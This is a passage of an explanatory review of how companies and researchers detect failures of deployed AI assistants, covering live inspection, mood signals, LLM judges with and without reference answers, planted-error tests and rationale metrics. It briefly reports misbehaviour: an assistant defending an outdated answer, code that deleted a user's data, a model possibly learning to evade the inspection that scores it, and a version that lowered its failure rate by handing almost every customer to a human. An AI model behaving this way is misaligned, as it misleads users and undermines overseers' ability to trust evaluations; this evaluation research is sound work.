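where *B* is the number of confirmed failures and *Q* is the number of conversations in the batch, including those that never got a full analysis. If a batch has 10,000 conversations, the system analyses 300 and the reviewer confirms 120, the rate is 1.2%. As long as the confirmations are right, the true failure rate can't be lower, but it could be much higher, since the other 9,700 may contain failures too.

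Two conversations from August 2026 show how the inspection works. In the first, a customer wanted a refund for an order he had cancelled because the driver was late. The assistant never told him his refund's status, and it showed him an order from a different merchant. The reviewer eventually classed this apparent failure as expected behaviour, because the lookup tool had found no order number, and in that case the company's rules allow the assistant only to ask the customer to pick the order.

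In the second case, a customer had paid for an order that the merchant never confirmed. She named the merchant, but the assistant looked up an older order from a different merchant and told her, accurately, that it had been delivered. When she corrected the assistant, it acknowledged the mistake but then showed her a card with the same wrong order, and she pressed "confirm". A check of whether the assistant's statement about the delivery was supported would have passed it, and a program that counted clicks might have recorded her as satisfied. The reviewer confirmed a failure because the customer's messages showed that the assistant had the wrong order. The two inspections took 26 and 18.5 minutes.

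Neither inspection used a reference answer, but both relied on the company's written rules, which partly substituted for an expert's rationale. The method would be harder to apply to an assistant that gives open-ended advice.

The lookup tool had also returned the wrong order in the second case, so the fault may not have been the model's alone. The team tries to separate the model's mistakes from those of tools, rules or the inspection itself, and trains the model only on its own. It did this five times:

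| Version | Confirmed-bad rate, simulated cases | Simulated cases passed | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CARE-31B | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 |
| After round 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 |
| After round 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 |
| After round 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| After round 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | – |

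The impressive fall from 6.42% to 1.97% was measured on 559 simulated cases that Jiang and colleagues kept fixed for all versions. They use the live rate only for monitoring, because the mix of customers changes from week to week. However, live inspection found the failures that the model learned from.

The only live comparison is customer satisfaction, measured as the share of ratings with four or five stars. The final lead of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.47), so the two models were about equal. Satisfaction also didn't always move with the confirmed-bad rate, which improved after the first round while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points, although the early periods had few ratings.

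The low final rate is also limited as evidence because the same inspection procedure found the training failures and scored the simulated conversations. The model may partly have learned to avoid what that procedure flags. Jiang and colleagues have yet to report how well the procedure's results match human annotators' judgments. The rate can also fall without the assistant improving. One experimental version handed almost every customer to a human in its first reply. Its confirmed-bad rate was just 1.88%, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

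### Users' reactions as a lead

While Keeta's inspectors had rules to apply, OpenAI has tried to find failures for which nobody had written a rule or a test. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company's reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then looked for anything ChatGPT had done that might explain the change, and grouped similar problems together.

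Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The usefulness of this signal depends on the underlying rates, which Sheahan doesn't give. If the mood worsened in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, flagging by mood alone would catch 20 conversations with violations, miss 90, and flag 980 that had none. Mood can suggest which conversations to check, but the judge still has to work out what went wrong.

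Some of the problems it found would be hard to put in a fixed benchmark. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake from out-of-date sources and stood by its answer when the user objected. No expert could have written the reference answer in advance, because the earthquake hadn't happened yet. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to do more. Each message was harmless on its own, so the fault appeared only when they were read together.

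In a third case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing everything. Sheahan notes that the error would have been hard to detect without the user's response. Another case, in which a user wanted help with messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, was found partly by luck. The model detected the conversation because it mistook the distress in the messages for the user's own.

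OpenAI checked the method in two ways. Without being told what to look for, the judges found differences that users had already reported between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than the still older o1. Problems were more common in that set than in ordinary traffic, where a larger share of the same judge's alarms would be false because more of the conversations are harmless.

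### Errors that users don't notice

One objection is that people can't react to an error they don't see. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified failures in about 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and in another 9% the signs were mixed.

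Whether users object to a poor reply also depends on their skill. In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof found that about 86% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users, compared with 22% among the most skilled. Skilled users pushed back when a reply was poor, so a company that counted complaints might conclude that it served them worst, although they succeeded more often at complex tasks.

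Defenders of live scoring reply that a judge can read the assistant's answer as well as the user's reaction. If an assistant contradicts itself or answers the wrong question, the transcript contains evidence of the failure even if the user says nothing. The invisible failures in the first study support this, since a language model found them in the transcripts. It looked for 50 kinds of sign in the assistant's messages and only 13 in the user's.

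The 79% figure is less reliable than it looks, however. Two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, so they applied the categories similarly, but they could have made the same mistakes. The most common invisible failure was a user leaving abruptly, and some of those users may have been satisfied. The invisible share fell to 50% among conversations with more than one user message.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But the users never saw the new answers, so they could not object to them.

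The reply is also weaker when the judge is no more capable than the assistant. Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models whose conversations it labelled, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that a company monitoring a frontier model won't have that advantage. If the judge and the assistant make the same error about consumer law, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct.

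Other errors leave no trace in the log. Keeta's reviewer could tell that the assistant had the wrong order because the customer had named the merchant. If the customer had written only "my order" and then confirmed the card, the conversation would have looked exactly like a correct one. Only ten conversations ended up in Potts and Sudhof's category for failures without any recognizable sign. A judge that sees no sign of failure will usually record a success, so the low count may not support their conclusion that their method has few blind spots.

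## Whether a judge needs a reference answer to recognise errors

When a customer writes only "my order" and the assistant looks up the wrong one, an LLM judge may find nothing in the log that shows the mistake. If the judge also had the right order number, it could catch the error. Defenders of fixed benchmarks cite such cases to argue that a judge needs a reference answer. Advocates of live scoring reply that references also make judges reject good answers that the reference writer didn't anticipate. Researchers have tested both claims by having the same judge grade the same answers with and without a reference.

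### Higher scores without the answer

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges need a reference answer to assess tool calls, the structured commands an assistant uses to search for a hotel or look up an order. They gave voice assistants 313 examples from Confetti, a benchmark of conversations that includes the correct call for each request. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies of three models, once with the correct call in the prompt and once without it. A program also scored the replies against the correct call, giving partial credit for text values with a similar meaning.

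| Model | Program's score | Judges with the correct call | Judges without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 70.4% | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 59.2% | 69.6% | 76.6% |

All three models scored five to seven points higher when the judges didn't have the correct call. The ranking stayed the same only because the table averages the two judges' scores. GPT-5 alone ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live above Qwen3-Omni with the reference (78.8% to 77.1%) and below it without (81.1% to 83.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live first both times, but Laskar and colleagues suspect that it favours models from its own family. A team could therefore use either method to rule out GPT-Realtime-1.5, but not to choose between the top two.

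The higher scores could mean that the judges missed errors, or that they stopped rejecting good replies for harmless differences from the reference. Some of the rejected replies were clearly good. One user asked about the capital of Jamaica, and the model correctly described Kingston. Both judges failed the reply when they had the reference, because the reference required a document search, and both passed it when they had no reference.

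Another case is less clear. A user asked for a hotel in Portland, and the assistant asked for dates and preferences before searching, but the reference answer required an immediate search. When judging without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the question as a sensible step, while GPT-5 still rejected it. The human annotators agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the judges may also have passed some real errors. The prompt for judging without a reference asked whether the assistant had picked the right tool, but didn't mention the call's details, such as the city or the date. Wrong details were the most common fault when the model handled a request correctly as text but incorrectly as speech. The study can't show how many of the extra passes were deserved, because people reviewed only 200 replies on which the two judges disagreed.

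Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found stronger signs of leniency. In tests in three languages, their judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit without a reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on the human-labelled sample.

### Judges that accept too much

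Overall accuracy can obscure how much a lenient judge misses. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models explain to high-school students what was wrong with 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback, for example, suggested an incorrect fix or referred to code the student hadn't written. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback.

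Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%.

Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge can agree with the experts on most of it and still miss most of the invalid pieces. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, and it accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It agrees with the experts on about 907 pieces, fewer than the 925 it would agree on if it accepted everything. Its estimate of the share of valid feedback is close, at 94.4% against a true 92.5%. But only 19 of the 56 pieces it rejects are invalid, and it accepts the other 56 invalid pieces.

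Voting helped only slightly. By majority vote, the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues also correct the overall pass rate for known judge error, but a team can't use the corrected rate to identify which answers were wrong.

The judges in this study are now old, and the task is narrow. Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of legal question answering, two people checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers against official answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of the right ones, and wrongly accepted 0.9%, or about 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge. A team can't assume that its own judge is lenient,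 so it needs to measure false passes and false alarms separately.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. To test this in *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers. One question is what expense a business should record for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease. The answer is $7,875, although the business has paid only $3,000 by then. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Experts marked the answers, and five of the six models then judged them.

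The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges and the experts.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions the judge got right** | | | |
| No reference | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Expert's reference | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
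| **Questions the judge got wrong** | | | |
| No reference | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Expert's reference | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Krumdick and colleagues found that, on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts without a reference were barely better than chance. An expert's reference raised kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first helped little, because that reference was wrong too. A small judge with an expert's reference could do better than a much larger one without it.

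Newer judges could answer more of these questions. But companies also use newer models as assistants, and the remaining errors will tend to be on questions that are hard for both the judge and the assistant. This is the best argument for references, because a team is least likely to find these errors by other means.

A person doesn't have to write every reference, however. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, and 0.46 without a reference. The experts had confirmed that GPT-4o's answers were right. This check matters because the researchers found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

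All the experts' references included the full working, so they were ground-truth rationales as well as reference answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the final answer alone would have helped.

### What the assistant read

A live judge may have no reference answer, but it can often be given the material the assistant used. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't say. In three attempts, a judge given only this reply found no fault with it. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

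Kumar and colleagues measured the same effect on a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

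For errors of this kind, a team gains more by logging the source the assistant read than by paying for a better judge or writing reference answers. The judge may not need the whole source, since in one of the experiments the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. The source doesn't help, though, when the assistant fetched the wrong record.

### References that are wrong or ignored

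A reference can also make a judge worse. Krumdick's team edited some of the human references so that they looked much the same but gave a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with none. References taken at random from other questions did not lower kappa, which was 0.50, presumably because the judges could tell that they were irrelevant. The edited references mostly led judges to mark correct answers as wrong, since those answers no longer matched the reference. An out-of-date reference would create the same problem.

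Sometimes a judge ignores the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and instructed judges to grade by the new answers. For a question about a goalkeeper, for instance, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should accept an answer that names Joyce John II and reject one that names Buffon.

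On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 77.1% with wrong but plausible replacements and 49.8% with random ones. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

Nobody would use Joyce John II as a real reference answer, but a company's correct answer can also differ from what a model learned in training. If a laptop maker covers accidental drops, which most warranties exclude, a judge that relies on its training over the reference might reject the right answer. Newer models seem much less prone to this. GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four question sets. On one set, Qwen3-30B lost 28.9 points in its ordinary version and 7.2 in its reasoning version.

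A judge can be wrong even when it bases its verdict on a correct reference, as Karp and colleagues found when GPT-4o marked the Polish exam with the official answers. In *VADE* (2026), a judge received a reference analysis and a list of points to check for 60 answers about finance and law. It agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of the points but on only 81.7% of whole answers, because an answer had to pass on every point and there were about ten points per answer. The reviewers failed six of the 30 answers that the judge had passed.

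### A reference written for another customer

The stored answer closest to a live question often gives the right procedure but with another customer's values. Chhabra and colleagues designed CARGO, their method for Dell's support assistant, so that the judge wouldn't mistake the differing values for errors.

CARGO tells the judge to use the reference only as an example of the procedure, and to check the values against the facts known about the live case. Each factual claim gets one of three statuses:

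- **Supported:** the known facts establish the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the claim conflicts with a known fact.
- **Unverifiable:** the known facts don't settle the claim.

Only contradicted claims count as hallucinations:

contradiction rate = contradicted claims / all claims

If a warranty reply makes five claims, and the known facts support two, contradict one and don't settle the other two, the contradiction rate is 20%. CARGO reports the 40% of claims it can't verify but doesn't penalise the assistant for them, because the assistant often fetches details that the judge doesn't receive.

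To test the method, Chhabra's team made 246 short answers from ten templates, so that they knew which ones a judge should penalise. Fifty were correct answers about a different case from the one in the reference. Another 96 added details that the judge couldn't verify but should let pass under CARGO's rule. Fifty contradicted a known fact. The last 50 gave a corrupted procedure, for example with a missing step, the wrong policy, or "eligible" changed to "not eligible".

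A judge could avoid false alarms on this test by passing everything, so the researchers scored each method with a discrimination index:

*DI* = *TP* − *FP*

*TP* is the share of faulty answers that the judge penalises, and *FP* is the share of acceptable answers that it penalises. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes everything or penalises everything. The table shows the share of each kind of answer penalised by gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two judge models.

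| What the judge received | Correct, different case | Unverifiable details | Contradicted fact | Corrupted procedure | *DI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 44% | 64% | 96% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Reference to compare with | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Reference and live facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| CARGO | 0% | 3% | 100% | 20% | 0.58 |

The judge with an ordinary reference penalised every answer, so its verdicts did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Dell's live monitoring had previously used this setup. In one example, a user asked about case 171056262 and the assistant replied that it was "Pending Customer". The reference said that case 215474133 was closed, so the judge gave the reply zero for correctness because the case number and status differed. Adding the live facts to the prompt made no difference, because the judge still treated the reference's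 values as correct.

CARGO removed the false alarms on correct answers and still detected every contradicted fact. Most of the improvement came from its scoring definitions, under which the judge assesses correctness against the live facts. On a smaller set of 150 answers, giving the ordinary reference-based judge these definitions raised its index to 0.49.

But CARGO missed 80% of the corrupted procedures. It caught 10 of the 26 missing steps, none of the 10 reversed conclusions and none of the 14 wrong policies. Whenever it passed a corrupted answer, it gave as a reason that the answer didn't contradict the live facts. But the live facts rarely show which policy applies, and the judge was supposed to get that from the reference. So CARGO could pass a reply that tells a customer with a valid warranty that she isn't eligible for a repair.

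Chhabra's team added an instruction to check values against the live facts and procedures against the reference, but the index hardly changed. They also had two language models annotate 40 answers using written guidelines that included an example of this mistake, with a third model to settle disagreements. The models still caught only three of ten corrupted procedures. The team suggests checking each step of the procedure separately, but hasn't tested this.

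The judge without a reference caught 66% of the corrupted procedures, but it also penalised 57% of the acceptable answers. This is the opposite of the leniency that Jain's team found, possibly because of the judge's instructions. Dell's judge had to score answers for hallucination without seeing any of the facts behind them, so any detail could seem unsupported. Its high score on contradicted facts is less impressive because the contradiction was usually in a case number or service tag, which the question often contained.

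The index also depends on what counts as acceptable. Of the 96 answers with unverifiable details, 46 contained invented ones, and CARGO passed 43 of these. It had no way to check the details, but a customer given an invented repair date has still received a wrong answer. If those 46 counted as faulty, CARGO's index would drop from 0.58 to about 0.43.

These answers were synthetic and averaged only 24 words, and Chhabra and colleagues have not yet reported results from live conversations. There is strong evidence that a literal comparison fails when the reference concerns another customer, but weaker evidence about how well CARGO would work in daily use.

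### Questions with several defensible ratings

Even a correct reference for the right case can mislead a judge. Kumar's team asked judges to check a summary of a news article for errors. Giving the judges the article raised the share of their complaints that pointed at real errors, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, and the judges may have treated such differences as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

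People's ratings also become harder to use as a standard when more than one answer is acceptable. Teams usually test a judge by asking several people to rate the same replies, taking the majority rating as the "gold label", and counting how often the judge agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this test can go wrong when people must choose one rating but think several are reasonable.

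Suppose the assistant answers the hinge question by asking for a photograph, and ten people are asked whether the reply is helpful. Two think that only "yes" is reasonable, three think that only "no" is, and five could defend either. If one of those five picks "yes" and four pick "no", the count is three to seven and the gold label is "not helpful". If four pick "yes" and one picks "no", the count is six to four and the label becomes "helpful", although nobody's opinion has changed.

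Guerdan's team expresses this as

*O* = *F*(*E* *θ*\*)

Here *θ*\* gives the shares of people who, on careful reading, would consider only "yes", only "no", or both ratings reasonable. *E* describes how lapses of attention change which ratings people consider reasonable, and *F* describes how they then choose one of those ratings. *O* gives the resulting shares of "yes" and "no" ratings, which are all the team normally sees. A judge can match people's real views and still disagree with *O* because it chooses differently when both ratings are reasonable.

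Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity depends heavily on context and the reader, so the loss would probably be smaller for a question such as whether a laptop is still under warranty. Letting people mark every rating they consider reasonable addresses the problem, as does adding a "maybe" option with instructions to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

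People disagree even when a question is supposed to have one right answer. Three experts graded answers to Krumdick's finance questions, which were meant to be unambiguous. They had reference answers and instructions to fail any answer that contained an error, but all three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the answers. For 14%, they reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. The researchers left these out, so the study's kappas describe the clearer cases, while a judge in live use would also face the unclear ones.

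Some disagreements between annotators are about whether two answers differ enough to prefer one. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of answers and allowed ties. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When both preferred an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These figures come from five annotators and exclude a sixth who agreed less with the others. The exclusion makes the remaining ratings more consistent, but it could also remove a reasonable minority view.

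Disagreements can be much larger when graders weigh reasons differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer to which three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The candidate's conclusion was acceptable, but the answer didn't cite the decisive provision, which the examiner who gave 1 point considered a fundamental gap. Three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner had given a mark near that average. A reference solution would show that the provision was missing, but the graders would also need a rule for how many points to deduct.

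### Testing a judge with planted errors

A team can find out whether its own judge needs references by planting errors in replies that experts have confirmed as correct. It copies each reply and changes one thing, so that it knows what is wrong without having to rely on a disputed rating. For the laptop maker, the changes could include:

| Change to a correct reply | Should the judge reject it? |
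|---|---|
| Give a delivery date that conflicts with the record | Yes |
| Apply a three-year warranty instead of a two-year one | Yes |
| Leave out the check for damage from a fall | Yes |
| Invent a repair date that the log can't confirm | Yes |
| Say the same thing in different words | No |
| Ask for a photograph before confirming that the repair is covered | No, if company policy allows it |

The judge then grades every version with the conversation alone, with the conversation and logged records, and with both plus a reference answer. If the company plans to match live questions to stored answers, as Dell does, it should also test references written for other customers. For each condition, the team counts how many errors of each kind the judge catches and how many acceptable replies it rejects. A single average would hide a result like CARGO's, where the judge caught every contradiction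 but missed most procedural errors.

The team should also look at the judge's reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. For instance, Dell's ordinary judge rejected every answer with a contradicted fact, but it would have rejected those answers even without the contradiction.

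Controls can reveal when a judge isn't using the reference properly. For each legal case in *GPBam* (2026), the judges also grade the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A sound judge should give the first a high mark and the other two low marks. The team can also have its judge answer the questions without help and report results separately for the questions it gets wrong, since Krumdick's findings suggest that a reference matters most there.

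The test needs enough examples of each kind. If a judge catches 40 of 50 wrong warranty terms, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. A sample of that size is enough to tell a good judge from a poor one, but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

The results can differ by type of error, so the team can decide separately for each type. If the judge catches conflicting dates equally well with and without references, the team can let it check for them in live conversations. If it catches wrong warranty terms only when it has a reference, the team could add the current terms to the judge's prompt and repeat the test, or evaluate warranty answers only on the fixed benchmark.

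Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones an assistant makes. CARGO's detection rate for corrupted procedures rose from 10% to 20% when Chhabra's team enlarged its test set, and the team warns that the rate depends on how the corruptions are written. The test should therefore include some real mistakes that experts have found in live conversations, with a corrected version of each reply for comparison.

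## Whether reasoning can be checked without a reference rationale

A team can plant errors in replies confirmed to be correct to see which wrong answers its judge catches. But the judge can also reach a right verdict through bad reasoning, such as by citing a three-year warranty that doesn't exist. Live conversations don't include an expert's rationale that would expose this, so researchers have proposed several automated substitutes.

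| Measure | What it measures | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | How the model's confidence changes when it reads only the rationale, or everything except the rationale | The assistant's model, its probabilities, and the ability to rerun it on edited text |
| Simulatability | How much the rationale helps another model predict the answer | The assistant's answers and explanations |
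| Support between statements | Whether each statement follows from earlier ones | The text of the reply and its context |

Only sufficiency and comprehensiveness need the probabilities that the assistant's own model gives its answers.

### Keeping or removing the rationale

Researchers designed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for models that classify a text, where the rationale is a set of highlighted words. Suppose a small model reads a repair record and labels it "covered" or "not covered". Someone highlights the delivery date, the cracked hinge and the note that the laptop was never dropped. The team then runs the model on four versions of the record:

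| What the model reads | Probability of "covered" |
|---|---|
| The whole record | 0.90 |
| Only the highlighted words | 0.85 |
| Everything except the highlighted words | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.40 |

In the version that Carton and colleagues use, both scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(whole) − *p*(rationale only)) = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(whole) − *p*(rationale removed)) = 0.40

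The comprehensiveness looks poor because this model leans towards "covered" even when its input is empty. Removing the whole record lowers the probability by only 0.50, so a fall of 0.40 is most of the maximum possible fall. Carton and colleagues therefore divide by that maximum, which gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. An empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.50, so the normalized sufficiency is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

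*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) notes that these metrics need no human rationales, unlike metrics that count the words highlighted by both a model and a person. But many companies rent their model through a service that may return only text, not probabilities. They could roughly estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and taking the share of "covered" replies, but this costs more and is less precise.

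A bigger obstacle is that an assistant explains its answer in sentences, which may leave out information needed to reach that answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. That explanation is reasonable to someone who has read the question, but it isn't meant to replace the question. On one set of such questions, a model given only the human explanations and the answer options was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% when it was also given the questions. The gap was only one percentage point on another set, whose annotators were told to write explanations that stood on their own.

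Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank two rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a short rationale keeps the probability at 0.88 on its own, but removing it only lowers the probability to 0.85, because the record repeats the same facts elsewhere. A longer one gives 0.60 on its own and 0.30 when removed. The short rationale scores better on sufficiency, but the longer one scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur and argue that they needn't be measurement errors. The requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour doesn't settle which comparisons should count, so that choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which has to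 give the main reasons for the decision.

### Human rationales that scored badly

The dispute over these metrics goes back to 2020, when Carton and colleagues used them to score human rationales. Researchers had been treating human rationales as a gold standard for judging model rationales, and the automated metrics as a fallback. If both standards measured the same quality, human rationales should have scored well on the metrics.

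Human rationales did not reliably score well. The six datasets included film reviews, abusive comments on Wikipedia and claims to check against an encyclopedia. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, the human rationales' comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was also lower with RoBERTa than with much simpler models. The rationales were the same for every model, so using a more accurate model had lowered their sufficiency scores.

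Four of the paper's examples show how this can happen:

| What the annotator highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an album's release date, without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotator left out necessary information |
| One of two insults in a comment | 1.0 | 0.001 | The annotator missed the other insult, which was enough by itself |
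| "Sits" and "laying", to show that two descriptions of a man conflict | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model had not learned that the words conflict |
| Nothing, in a friendly comment | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text |

The album and insult examples point to a weakness in annotated benchmarks, because experts too can leave out a step that seems obvious to them. If the warranty expert's rationale left out the check for damage from a fall, a judge that relied on it would accept replies that skipped the check.

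The other two examples count against the metrics. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's confidence then falls, the team can't tell whether the cause is missing evidence or the strange input. Carton's team trained RoBERTa again on rationales alone, and its accuracy on such texts rose on four of the six datasets, so the unfamiliar format had probably caused some of its earlier errors.

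A third possibility is that the rationales and the metrics are both sound but describe different things. An expert's rationale explains why an answer is right, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure which words affect one particular model. Suppose the warranty model has learned that customers who mention a receipt usually have valid claims. Removing the delivery date, which the expert cites, would hardly change the model's confidence, so the expert's rationale would score badly even though it is correct. The low score would be useful evidence about the model, but by itself it would show only that the model and the expert rely on different parts of the record.

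### Helping another model predict the answer

Simulatability works with ordinary sentences. In Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), *FRAME*, it is the difference that an explanation makes to a second model, called the simulator, as it tries to predict the first model's answer:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the assistant's verdict on 70 of 100 warranty questions, and on 85 when it is also given the assistant's explanations. The explanations raise its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Wiegreffe and colleagues had a simulator predict the correct answer rather than the assistant's. They found that human explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points on three datasets, while explanations from the small models of the time lowered it by one or two points on one dataset and by 6 to 13 points on the other two.

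However, a rationale can help a simulator most easily by stating the answer. Chan and colleagues even use the predicted answer itself as the rationale that should score highest. "The repair is covered because your warranty covers it" would score very well, although it explains nothing.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to remove this advantage by comparing each rationale with an empty one that merely joins the question and the answer into a sentence. They train one evaluation model to predict the answer from the empty rationale alone and another to predict it from both. The score is the difference in log probability:

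REV = log *p*(answer | rationale and empty rationale) − log *p*(answer | empty rationale)

If a rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.60 to 0.90, its score is ln(0.90 / 0.60) ≈ 0.41. A rationale that adds nothing scores about zero, and one that points to another answer scores below zero. The evaluation models supply these probabilities, so the team doesn't need them from the assistant. On a set of common-sense questions, REV gave empty rationales low scores, while two older versions of simulatability gave them high scores.

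But REV can also give a positive score to a rationale for a wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Simulatability and REV might both reward the claim about a three-year warranty, because it is new information that supports "covered" and neither metric tests whether it is true.

### Tracing each statement back to the facts

The simplest way to check reasoning is to show it to an LLM judge and ask for mistakes, but the reasoning can mislead the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had judges mark answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Every judge was more likely to accept wrong answers when it also saw reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1.

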